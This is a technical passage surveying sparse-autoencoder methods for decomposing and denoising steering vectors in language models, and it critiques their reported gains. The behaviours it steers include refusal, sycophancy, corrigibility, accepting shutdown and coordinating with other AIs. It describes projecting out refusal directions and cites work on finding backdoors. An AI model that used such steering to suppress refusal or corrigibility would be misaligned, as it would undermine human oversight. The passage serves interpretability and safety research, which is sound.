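A researcher can also discard the encoder and search the dictionary directly. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, introduced this approach to SAE research using an existing algorithm called gradient pursuit. All coefficients cⱼ start at zero, and each step begins with the part of the vector that remains unexplained:

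r = v − Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ

Gradient pursuit selects the feature with the largest inner product dⱼ·r. It then changes the coefficient of every feature selected so far in proportion to that feature's inner product with r, using the step size that shrinks r the most. This helps when directions overlap because it keeps correcting earlier coefficients, which ordinary matching pursuit sets only once.

This avoids the problem with b, which belongs to the encoder, but it doesn't solve the problem of signs. Google DeepMind's version resets negative coefficients to zero, to match the way SAEs work. Given A − B, it selects only C, with a coefficient of 0.88. This result is wrong even though it accounts for 97% of the vector's squared length, so a good fit is not evidence that the features are right. Allowing negative coefficients doesn't correct the result. The search still selects C first and ends with 0.83C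 − 0.17B, which fits perfectly and has smaller coefficients than A − B. Three directions in a plane are an extreme case, but pairs such as 14004 and 3517 create the same ambiguity in a real dictionary.

Results with behaviours were mixed. In an experiment described on the Alignment Forum, gradient pursuit reduced a refusal vector from Phi-3 Mini to two features, one of which was most active on apologies. Projecting the two-feature version out of the model's activations suppressed refusals better than projecting out the original vector, without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. But the evaluation used only 100 prompts, and the original vector was estimated indirectly from the weights of a modified model.

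The same researchers reduced a sycophancy vector to three features. One was active on answers, including some incorrect ones, one on repeated phrases, and one on multiple-choice questions after the answer. Steering with their combination worked less well than steering with the original vector. For Gemma models, they found no small combination of features that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering. The multiple-choice feature could be a real confound, since the vector came from multiple-choice questions, or it could be an error like C. Gradient pursuit can't distinguish these possibilities because it uses only the finished vector.

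### Fine-tuning the coefficients

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output. They studied task vectors, which are average activations at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small". Adding the vector for this task to a prompt without examples makes the model give opposites.

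Direct encoding worked badly even for task vectors, which are averages rather than differences, so they still contain m and shouldn't need negative coefficients. In Gemma 1 2B, it activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction had a weaker effect than the original vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute this partly to the averaging, which combines information from many activations into a vector unlike any single one. Gradient pursuit with 5 or 20 features also didn't work well enough.

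Their alternative starts from the encoder's output θ and trains it to minimise

L(θ) + λΣⱼ|θⱼ|,

where L(θ) is the model's loss on the correct answers when steered with Σⱼ θⱼdⱼ. This reduced the number of active features by 50–80% in several models while preserving the effect of the task vectors. An earlier post on the method, *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, had reported a reduction from about 100 features to about 10 in Phi-3 Mini. Many of those that remained had a clear connection to the task. For example, a feature for opposites was active on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word. Training from random starting values failed.

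The trained vectors sometimes worked better than the originals. A vector for translating single English words into Spanish had a loss of 18.1 when applied to whole sentences, and the trained version had a loss of 14.7. This helps with steering, but it also means the new coefficients don't describe what the original vector contained. The post compares the method to fine-tuning and rates its faithfulness to the original vector as low. Entangled behaviours are a further problem because the loss rewards anything that makes the target answer more likely and doesn't penalise side effects. If praise makes a sycophantic answer more likely, training favours keeping the praise features.

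### Encoding both sides before subtracting

To fix this, Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations before subtracting them. The order matters because σ is not linear. The coefficient of feature j is then f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻, as in the formula above. The encoder receives only real activations, which still contain m, and the coefficients can have either sign. In the example, the texts with A activate only feature A and the texts with B activate only feature B, so the subtraction gives A − B. However, the SAE makes reconstruction errors on both sets of activations, and any difference between those errors is missing from the result.

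Google DeepMind had already tried this on GPT-2 XL, with a vector computed by subtracting activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those on "I talk about weddings constantly". The team measured how often the steered model used wedding vocabulary and how much the steering damaged its predictions on ordinary text. Subtracting the SAE reconstructions of the two sets of activations gave a vector that performed clearly worse than the original at medium steering strengths and slightly better at low and high ones.

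A vector built only from interpretable features of the positive prompt performed much worse than the original. In a related test, the team built a vector from the ten strongest features of the positive prompt at each position, and it performed much better when they also subtracted three or five features of the negative prompt. They could not explain why those features mattered so much, but the result supports Mayne and colleagues' point that negative coefficients contribute substantially to a concept vector's effect.

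*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives a clearer example, using the refusal direction in the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B. The two largest coefficients, 1.55 and 0.92, were for features active at the end of harmful requests. The third, −0.79, was for a feature active at the end of harmless ones. Direct encoding would miss a feature with a negative coefficient like this.

These figures come from an SAE trained on real chats. A second SAE, identical except that it was trained on general web text, gave far less relevant features. It took more than 32 of them to approximate the refusal direction better than one feature from the chat SAE did. Projecting the best chat feature out of the model's activations also suppressed refusals slightly better than projecting out the refusal direction. The comparison covers only one small model and one training run per dataset, but it shows that encoding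 both sides depends on the quality of the dictionary, which may have no feature for the behaviour if it was trained on the wrong texts.

Subtracting the codes (the lists of feature activations) has since become a common starting point. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, encode both prompts of each pair before comparing them, and *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025) also builds its vectors from contrast pairs in feature space. *SAE-SSV* (2025) uses the difference between mean codes as the initial value for further training. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes the usual method as selecting the features that best distinguish the two sets and sorting them into positive and negative. Hiramatsu and colleagues instead train an SAE on the differences themselves.

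Even correct coefficients may not be the best ones for steering, because adding one feature's direction also changes the readings of features that overlap with it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses the SAE's weights to predict these changes, and chooses coefficients that should make the features fire about as often as they do on the target texts. The paper tests this method by steering Llama 3.1 8B to ask each of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. The method beat one based on contrasting feature statistics for six of the seven.

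In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) ranked SAE features for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B in three ways: by encoding a probe's refusal direction directly, by comparing that direction with the decoder directions, and by subtracting the mean codes for 402 wrong answers from those for 147 refusals. Refusal here meant declining to answer a factual question, usually with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only one feature was in the top eight on all three lists. The SAE explained only half the variance in these activations, and a probe direction differs from a difference in means, so the disagreement has more than one possible cause.

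Adding the shared feature's decoder direction made the model begin with a typical refusal word on all 30 questions that it had answered wrongly, although only about a third of the replies became full refusals. A feature for apologies was in the top twenty on all three lists and active on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction at comparable strengths never produced an apologetic opening.

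## Building denoised concept vectors

When researchers encode the positive and negative texts with an SAE before subtracting, many features have nonzero coefficients, and most of them probably have little to do with the behaviour. To get a cleaner vector, researchers have to choose which features to keep. The SDCV method selects them using activation statistics, while SAE-RSV uses written descriptions of what each feature responds to.

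### SDCV: amplifying the features that differ most

SDCV stands for "sparse autoencoder-denoised concept vector". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, build one in five steps:

1. Encode the activation for every positive and negative text.
2. Score each feature by the difference between its mean activations on the two sets, divided by its variance.
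3. Multiply the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a number m and leave the rest alone.
4. Decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error.
5. Compute the concept vector from these modified activations, either as a difference in means or by training a probe.

Dividing by the variance favours features that differ reliably over features whose means differ only because of a few extreme values.

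A short calculation shows what the five steps do to a difference-in-means vector. Let I be the set of selected features. Step 4 decodes to b₀ + Σⱼ∉I fⱼdⱼ + m Σⱼ∈I fⱼdⱼ and then adds the error, h − b₀ − Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (m − 1) Σⱼ∈I fⱼdⱼ.

Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σⱼ∈I cⱼdⱼ, where cⱼ = f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻.

The new vector is the old one plus extra copies of the selected features' contributions. Despite its name, the method deletes nothing.

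Suppose v contains a target behaviour with strength 2, noise with strength 0.2 and a confound with strength 1, all in orthogonal directions, and that m = 10.

| Selected features | Target | Noise | Confound | Cosine of vector with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original vector) | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Target only | 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Target and confound | 20 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.89 |

Since the researcher chooses the steering strength α, only the direction of v′ matters. Dividing the second row by 10 gives 2, 0.02 and 0.1, so amplifying the selected features has the same effect as shrinking everything else to a tenth of its size. If the confound is among the selected features, it grows along with the target, and the direction hardly improves.

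Zhao and colleagues' first version, from May 2025, did delete features. It ranked them by the absolute difference in means alone and set all but the top k to zero before decoding. The same calculation then gives

v′ = v − Σⱼ∉I cⱼdⱼ,

which is ordinary subtraction, with an unwanted direction assembled from SAE features. The two versions also treat the reconstruction error differently. Deletion leaves the unreconstructed part of v at full strength, while amplification shrinks it relative to the selected features. Which is better depends on whether that part contains more of the target or more noise, and the SAE gives no information about this.

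With a probe, even the sign of the effect depends on the training settings. Zhao and colleagues train their probes with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Take a single selected feature x, labels y, and squared error in place of the logistic loss to keep the algebra short. The weight that minimises the average of (y − wmx)² plus λw² is

w = m·E[xy] / (m²·E[x²] + λ),

where E denotes an average. This weight grows with m only while m² is below λ/E[x²]. After that it shrinks, because a probe needs less weight to read a feature that someone has already amplified. The researcher then adds the probe's weights to ordinary activations, in which nobody has amplified anything. A large m combined with a weak penalty can therefore produce a steering vector with less of the selected feature than before.

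### How large the gains are

The tests used multiple-choice contrast pairs like those Panickssery and colleagues introduced, ranging from 290 pairs for corrigibility to 1,000 for sycophancy. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE of 131,072 features at layer 25. For each concept, the steered model answered 50 open-ended prompts, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers showed the behaviour. The reported success rate is the share of answers that showed the behaviour with steering minus the share without steering.

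For sycophancy, Zhao and colleagues report that SDCV raised the success rate from 10% to 22% with probes and from 18% to 24% with difference-in-means vectors. With 50 test prompts, these gains amount to six and three prompts, and a proportion near 20% has a standard error of almost 6 points.

Their abstract reports an improvement of 4–16%, but the smallest gain in the Llama table is 2 points, for corrigibility, which rose from 28% to 30%. There was little room for a larger gain because the unsteered model was already corrigible on 34 of the 50 prompts, so no method could have gained more than 32 points. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, several comparisons were ties, and in one the success rate fell from 10% to 8%.

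Zhao and colleagues searched seven values of k, five values of m and steering strengths from 0.3 to 0.8. They describe one set of examples for building the vectors and another for testing, but no third set for choosing among the settings. If they chose settings by their test results, the reported rates are probably too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. The plain vector has no k or m to tune, so its rates would be less inflated.

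The table in the first version shows how much this can matter, because it gives the result for each of four values of k, from 1,000 to 10,000. These are the success rates for difference-in-means vectors in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Behaviour | Plain vector | Average over the four values of k | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38% | 40.5% | 46% |
| Refusal | 34% | 29% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22.5% | 26% |
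| Accepting shutdown | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Average | 19.7% | 21.8% | 25.7% |

Denoising appears to gain 6 points on average with the best k for each behaviour, but it gains about 2 with a typical k. Denoised probes, averaged over the four values of k, scored 3 points below the plain probe, mostly because success on AI coordination fell from 24% to between 4% and 12%. These figures are for deletion, not the later amplification, but the published version searched more settings on test sets of the same size.

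Zhao and colleagues also tested the noise explanation. Starting from the denoised activations, they added the unselected features back at increasing strength, up to about 12 times their natural level. Steering success generally fell, with occasional small rises that they attribute to chance or to flaws in the SAE. This shows that the unselected features are harmful when amplified, so they cannot all be other useful parts of the concept. It is weaker evidence that they do harm at their natural level in the original vector, because most of the test used vectors far noisier than researchers would normally use.

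Another problem is that the first version told GPT-4o mini to count an answer as sycophantic if it said "yes" or otherwise agreed, and to use the same criterion for AI coordination. An answer counted as a refusal if it said "no" or disagreed. A feature that simply makes the model say "yes" would therefore raise the scores for sycophancy and AI coordination, two of the six behaviours, even though it is a confound for both.

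### SAE-RSV: choosing features by what they mean

Statistical scores are least reliable when there are few examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, note that the scores then often pick out features for punctuation or common function words. Their method, SAE-RSV, uses the statistics only to select candidates, which are all the features that are more active on the positive examples. GPT-4o mini then classifies each candidate as related or unrelated to the behaviour, based on a short description of the feature.

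The features it rejects form a noise vector. If N is the set of rejected features, then

v_noise = Σⱼ∈N (f̄ⱼ⁺/F) dⱼ, where F = Σⱼ∈N f̄ⱼ⁺.

The method also looks for relevant features that the examples missed. It converts the descriptions of all the remaining features into text embeddings and ranks each feature by its average similarity to the accepted features minus its average similarity to the rejected ones. GPT-4o mini checks the highest-ranked features, and the average of the decoder directions that pass becomes v_useful. The final vector is

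v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful.

This is scaled subtraction again, with a language model choosing what goes into the unwanted direction. However, the weights in v_noise don't match the features' contributions to v. Feature j contributes (f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻)dⱼ to v, but v_noise weights it by f̄ⱼ⁺, its average activation on the positive examples alone. If one irrelevant feature averages 5.0 on the positive examples and 4.9 on the negative ones, and a second averages 1.0 and 0, they contribute 0.1 and 1.0 to v, but their weights in v_noise are 0.83 and 0.17. With α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 10, the values that Wang and colleagues use for sycophancy, the final vector has a coefficient of −7.8 on the first feature, which was almost harmless, and +3.3 on the second, which caused most of the contamination. With a hundred noise features, each weight is much smaller but still out of proportion to the feature's contribution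 to v.

The candidate list also leaves out every feature that is more active on the negative examples. Mayne and colleagues found that such features account for about half of the largest coefficients in vectors of this kind, so SAE-RSV never examines a large part of the possible noise.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 50 contrast pairs and 50 open-ended test questions per behaviour. The success rates in the next table are the raw share of answers that GPT-4o mini judged to show the behaviour.

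| Behaviour | Unsteered | Plain vector | Noise subtracted | Features added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 20% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| Corrigibility | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24% | 34% | 38% | 40% | 44% |
| Accepting shutdown | 72% | 78% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Average | 37.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% | 52.8% | 56.4% |

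The full method beat the plain vector on every behaviour. Two-thirds of the average gain came from adding features, which isn't denoising. Subtracting the noise vector alone changed the outcome on only one or two questions per behaviour. For corrigibility, the plain vector did slightly worse than no steering, so it was a weak baseline.

An earlier method, developed for role-playing, picks features by their activation statistics. It averaged only 39.2% on the same tests, barely above the unsteered model and well below the plain difference in means. This supports Wang and colleagues' case against relying on such statistics when there are only 50 pairs, although their method could draw on information that the 50 pairs don't contain. On sycophancy, Wang and colleagues' method needed only 10 pairs to match the plain difference-in-means vector computed from 1,000.

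The results again depend on tuning. Wang and colleagues chose the three strengths and the number of added features for each behaviour, and they do not describe a separate set of questions for this tuning. For corrigibility, they show the success rate for 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. The 98% in the main results is the highest of these rates. The average is 90.4%, compared with 88% for the unsteered model.

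Wang and colleagues also conclude that more than 93.6% of the features captured by the plain vectors are noise, and that the plain vectors capture only 42.2% of the relevant features. On average, GPT-4o mini rejected 104 candidates and accepted 7.6, which makes the share of noise about 93.2%. Searching the dictionary added another 10.4 features, so 7.6 of the 18 relevant features came from the examples. Both percentages are based on counts of features, regardless of the size of their coefficients, so a hundred features with tiny coefficients could make up 93% of the count but very little of the vector's length. The total of 18 also includes only features that the method found and accepted, so it may not include every relevant feature in the SAE.

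In the tests on accepting shutdown, vectors with around 15–20 features performed best. Those with about five or fewer did poorly, and the method began to beat the plain vector at 13. Zhao and colleagues' first version kept between 1,000 and 10,000 features in a similar model.

Wang and colleagues give five examples of features that their meaning-based filter accepted for sycophancy. All five describe agreement or consensus, and none mentions flattery or giving up a correct answer. Adding them should promote agreement in general, including agreement with users who are right. One of the five, described as "expressions of agreement or affirmation in conversations", is also listed as relevant to corrigibility, so the filter keeps it in both refined vectors.

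Another feature that GPT-4o mini accepted for corrigibility concerns artificial intelligence and its interaction with humanity. This feature may reflect the topic of the questions, the confound already suspected in corrigibility vectors, rather than a willingness to be changed. GPT-4o mini could not distinguish the two from the description alone.

### Adding a feature's neighbours

Because of feature splitting, a ranking may place some pieces of a concept high and others low. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, by Liu, Wang and Zou, tries to recover the low-ranked pieces. They first checked whether the top-ranked features were the best choice. For Gemma-2-2B, they kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 150th, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100 features.

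The NIFS method selects k features from a pool of the 2k highest-ranked. Starting at the top, it takes a core feature and its neighbours, which are the features in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to its own, and repeats this until it has k features in total. It then multiplies each neighbour's coefficient by that neighbour's highest cosine similarity to any core feature, which reduces the influence of distant neighbours.

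Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four existing selection methods and tested them on two models and three tasks: following the given text when it conflicts with what the model has learned, writing with positive sentiment, and avoiding toxic language. Adding NIFS improved results in all 24 comparisons, by 1.4 points on average, and in 11 of a further 12 on the larger Gemma3-12B. This consistency suggests a real but small effect. Liu and colleagues also chose the number of neighbours on validation data, a precaution that neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe.

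The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, is hard to interpret. It came from the toxicity test on Llama-2-7B, where success means non-toxic output. Meaningless text is usually non-toxic, and Liu and colleagues report that this selection method inflated its scores by making the model produce such text. They limited the method to 100 features because using more damaged the output.

Their examples also suggest that weighting neighbours by similarity can favour the wrong features. Among the top five features for reducing toxicity, one responds to strong frustration or anger, and its nearest neighbour, for profanity, has a cosine of 0.20 with it. Another concerns differing perspectives in relationships, and its neighbours concern women's health at work (cosine 0.54) and programming errors (0.44). These irrelevant neighbours therefore keep about twice as much of their strength as the one for profanity.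 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NIFS depends on the quality of the original ranking. If a confound ranks highly, NIFS may also include its neighbours.

### Removing coordinates without an SAE

All these methods rest on the assumption that unwanted components in the vector make steering worse. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested how much of a refusal vector is needed. For three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they took vectors from a difference in means and from two kinds of training, then set some of each vector's coordinates to zero without using an SAE.

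| How they chose the coordinates to remove | Share they could remove with most of the effect left |
|---|---|
| At random | about 40% |
| Smallest values first | about 80% |
| By estimated effect on the output | about 85–96%, depending on the model |

In Llama 3.2 3B, keeping only 9 of a difference-in-means vector's 3,072 coordinates made it about 5% less successful at getting the model to answer harmful requests from one of the test sets.

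The random removals are the most informative for denoising. If a vector's squared length is spread evenly over its coordinates, removing 40% of them at random leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is √0.6, or about 0.77. Steering still mostly works despite this large random error in the direction. In the worked example, the noise of 0.2 was a tenth as strong as the target and would lower the cosine by only 0.005 on its own. Removing noise of that size can hardly matter if refusal steering still mostly works at a cosine of 0.77.

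Cheng and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many coordinates. The vectors from the three sources also suggest this, because they worked through largely the same connections in the model even though their cosines with one another were only 0.10–0.42. The study covers only refusal, which is unusually easy to steer, so subtler behaviours may tolerate less error. It also measures how well the vectors steer refusal, but a vector can keep its full effect on refusal while changing other behaviours.

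### Why a confound passes a statistical filter

Because more data shrinks noise but not a confound, a statistical filter treats the two very differently. Return to the model that praises the user in 60% of its sycophantic answers and 20% of its other answers. Suppose that an SAE has a feature for praise, with a value of 1 when praise is present and 0 when it isn't. With n answers on each side, the expected difference in means is 0.4, and its standard error is

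√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8)/n] = √(0.4/n).

The difference is therefore √(0.4n) standard errors from zero, which is 6.3 standard errors with 100 answers on each side and 20 with 1,000. A feature unrelated to the contrast typically lies within one or two standard errors of zero, however large n is. Among 131,072 such features, the largest chance difference would be about 4.5 standard errors if their averages were roughly normally distributed. More data therefore makes noise easier to filter out, but also makes the confound more certain to pass the filter.

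Two sources support the claim about noise. Braun found that as the number of pairs grew, steering vectors generally moved closer to a reference vector computed from 500 pairs, though how quickly depended on the behaviour. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 40% of their training pairs with strings of random characters. This shortened the steering vector but barely changed its direction, so raising the steering strength could largely compensate.

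When Anderson and colleagues instead created an artificial confound by replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour, and steering began to produce it. They then replaced the ordinary mean with a robust estimator, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the data. With up to 30% random text in the data, the resulting vector steered as well as one from clean data. The estimator also worked well when the added behaviour pointed roughly the opposite way from the intended one. It was less consistent when the two behaviours were similar, such as coordinating with other AIs and seeking power, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.80. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the estimator fails to separate the overlapping examples and discards some of the good ones. In the praise example, a robust mean has even less basis for separating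 the two behaviours, because the same answers contain both the sycophancy and the praise.

Changing the extraction method doesn't remove a confound either. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied vectors meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's mistakes are concentrated in one of these classes, contrasting its successes with its failures mostly contrasts the two labels. This confound affected both the difference-in-means vector and one built from principal components. High classification accuracy doesn't rule out a confound, since the probes in *Probing the Probes* (2025) reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlated with the concept.

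Removing a confound requires information that the contrast lacks. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much this information helps. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and built a skewed dataset in which about 90% of the examples concerned one topic. They computed the plain steering vector as the mean for the target concept minus the average of the means for all the concepts. On the skewed data, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its score for steering, relevance and fluency was 0.306, compared with 0.565 on balanced data. When they used the topic labels to find the topic's direction and projected it out, the score rose to 0.583.

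Their own method reached 0.543 without topic labels. It uses examples of the other concepts, and finds the directions along which activations for the target concept vary strongly but activations for the other concepts do not. These are the leading eigenvectors of

S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts),

where S measures how widely a concept's activations spread around the common mean, and r sets the weight of the comparison. Projecting the plain vector onto these directions reduced its cosine with the topic to 0.07.

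The method still needed labelled examples of other concepts that varied along the same topic direction, even though it didn't use an SAE. If praise appeared only in the sycophantic examples, it would look like a distinctive part of sycophancy, and the projection would keep it. To separate the two, the researcher would need examples of praise without sycophancy, which a balanced contrast provides.

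## Training a sparse autoencoder on activation differences

Encoding both sets of texts before subtracting avoids the errors an SAE makes when it encodes a concept vector directly, but the SAE still has to represent everything in an activation, most of which is unrelated to the behaviour. Researchers can instead train the SAE on activation differences. Subtracting the activation on one text from the activation on another cancels whatever they share, so the SAE has to represent only what differs.

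*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trains an SAE on the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2026) clusters activation differences instead of training an SAE. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest theory, proving when an autoencoder trained on differences recovers the true concepts.

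### What a sparse shift autoencoder recovers

Joshi and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of concept directions aᵢ, then the difference between two activations is

h₂ − h₁ = Σᵢ δᵢaᵢ,

where δᵢ is the change in the strength of concept i. The sum only needs to include concepts that change in at least one pair in the dataset. In one of their examples, a pretty pink round matte frame becomes an ugly grey round metallic one. The shape and the object cancel, which leaves three changes.

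When there are more features than dimensions, as in ordinary SAEs, a linear encoder can't recover every feature without interference. Training on activation differences can avoid this problem, because there may be far fewer concepts that change within a set of pairs than dimensions, and then an exact linear encoder exists. The sparse shift autoencoder therefore has a linear encoder and a linear decoder (each with an offset) and no threshold, so its coefficients can be negative. Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error of the differences, subject to a limit β on the average number of nonzero coefficients.

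Without that limit, perfect reconstruction determines only the space that the concept directions span. Each learned direction could mix all the changing concepts, so steering with it could change all of them. Joshi and colleagues prove that if β equals the true average number of changes per pair, and the pairs are varied enough, every optimal solution has one decoder direction per concept, with only the order, length and sign of the directions undetermined. The proof shows that directions that mix concepts would need more nonzero coefficients on average.

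The angles between the concept directions don't matter, as long as no direction is a combination of the others. The method could therefore separate sycophancy from praise even if their directions overlapped heavily. The researcher would still have to steer with each direction to find out which concept it represents and which way it points.

### Which pairs are varied enough

The proof places two conditions on the pairs. For any two changing concepts, each must change in some pairs where the other doesn't. The sizes of the changes must also vary freely, so they can't take only a few values or keep a fixed ratio to one another. The pairs don't need to isolate a single concept, and a dataset can meet both conditions even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts.

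The earlier example of sycophancy and praise shows what each condition does. The model praises the user in 60% of its sycophantic answers and 20% of its other answers. S is the direction for sycophancy and P is the direction for praise. If every pair contains one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic answer, sycophancy changes in all pairs. Praise rises with it in 48% of pairs, falls in 8% and stays the same in 44%. The table compares the correct dictionary, S and P, with a dictionary that contains S and the merged direction S + P. Both reconstruct every difference perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the average number of nonzero coefficients.

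| Pairs | Sizes of changes | S and P | S and S + P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answer against other answer | All equal | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| Sycophantic answer against other answer | Vary freely | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Any two answers, half of them sycophantic | All equal | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Any two answers, half of them sycophantic | Vary freely | 0.98 | 1.18 |

Only the last row satisfies both conditions, and it is the only row where the training objective favours the correct dictionary. In the first row, the SAE learns the merged direction, just as an ordinary SAE does in absorption. In the second row, the correct dictionary and some incorrect ones score equally, so the SAE may learn S correctly but add any amount of S to its direction for praise. A researcher who then projected that "praise" direction out of a sycophancy vector would remove some of the sycophancy too.

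Standard behavioural data resembles the first two rows. In contrastive activation addition, the target behaviour changes in every pair, so a confound never changes without the target, which violates the first condition. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing texts at random, which would supply the missing combinations. But random texts differ in many ways, and the number of concepts that change across the dataset could soon exceed the few thousand dimensions of an activation.

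The theory also requires unchanged concepts to cancel exactly, as the table assumes. Two flattering answers rarely contain exactly the same degree of praise, so praise would change slightly in most such pairs. If praise were either fully present or absent, it would cancel exactly, but the sizes of its changes would not vary freely. Behaviours that form curves in activation space also violate the linear assumption.

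The proof limits the number of nonzero coefficients, but a count is hard to optimise in training, so Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values instead. This can favour the wrong dictionary even when both conditions hold. For example, the directions A and B from before, with a cosine of 0.6, might both change by about 1 in 90% of pairs, with A changing alone in 5% and B alone in 5%. The correct dictionary then has an average count of 1.90, against 1.95 for a merged dictionary of A and a unit vector along A + B. But the average sum of absolute values is about 1.90 for the correct dictionary and 1.80 for the merged one, so a limit of 1.85 would exclude the correct dictionary but allow the merged one.

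### Why ordinary SAEs lack the guarantee

Two ordinary SAEs can represent the same activation with different features even if they have learned the same dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. The directions A, B and C discussed earlier are a small example.

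Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles in the usual design. Coefficients can't be negative, so dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite features. Training doesn't prevent features that occur together from having similar directions. A one-step encoder may also be too simple to find the best sparse combination, even with the right dictionary.

They also show how to get close to a guarantee. The SAE must reconstruct well, the data must be dense and contain varied combinations of features, and features that occur together must be distinct enough. To make the last condition precise, they take the features active in any two activations from the data and require

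(1 − δ)Σⱼzⱼ² ≤ ‖Σⱼzⱼdⱼ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)Σⱼzⱼ²

for every choice of coefficients zⱼ on those features, with δ small. For A and B, the smallest possible δ is 0.6, the same as their cosine. Overlapping behaviours that occur together, such as sycophancy and praise, are therefore the hardest case. Nelson and colleagues also define identifiability more modestly than Joshi and colleagues do. They ask only that separate training runs agree.

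Other guarantees for ordinary SAEs are also conditional. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when concepts are so rare that almost every activation contains at most one, and no two concept directions have a positive cosine. The guarantee in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires few concepts per activation, concepts that are strong enough on average when present, and enough data. Sparse shift autoencoders replace the restrictions on angles between concept directions with restrictions on the pairs used for training. This suits entangled behaviours better, because an experimenter can choose the pairs but cannot control the angles.

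### How well the guarantee carries over to real texts

Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 3, 4 and 10 known concepts. For each concept, they found the learned coefficient that correlated with it most strongly. They then averaged these correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. The sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.99 or more in all three cases, while an affine baseline scored 0.77–0.87. They next tested the method on datasets of final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, and the table shows the same score for some of these.

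| What changes | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English word to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| English word to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage was largest for the two languages, where each pair changes one language or the other and so meets the first condition. For sycophancy and refusal, the method did much worse than a probe trained on labels, and its lead over ordinary SAEs on refusal was within the noise. With the small model Pythia-70M, it scored 0.43 on sycophancy, below all four ordinary SAEs. Both datasets consist of contrast pairs from Panickssery and colleagues in which the target behaviour always changes, so the theory does not predict better results.

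*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a separate study by a team that included two of the same researchers, also found that sparse shift autoencoders identified concepts as well as the best SAEs, or nearly as well. They handled correlated concepts well but generally did worse than supervised probes.

The proof also assumes that the dictionary has exactly as many features as there are changing concepts, a number nobody knows for real texts. When Joshi and colleagues made the dictionary larger than the number of concepts they had varied, the scores on five datasets fell from 0.93–0.99 to 0.69–0.76. Yet the learned directions came closer to the true differences between held-out pairs, so Joshi and colleagues warn against judging a method by this score alone.

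Most of their steering tests compared directions in activation space. They checked generated text only for gender, and their direction produced female pronouns at lower steering strengths than a direction from Gemma Scope did. They did not test whether steering against sycophancy leaves praise or genuine agreement intact.

### Steering Vector Dissection

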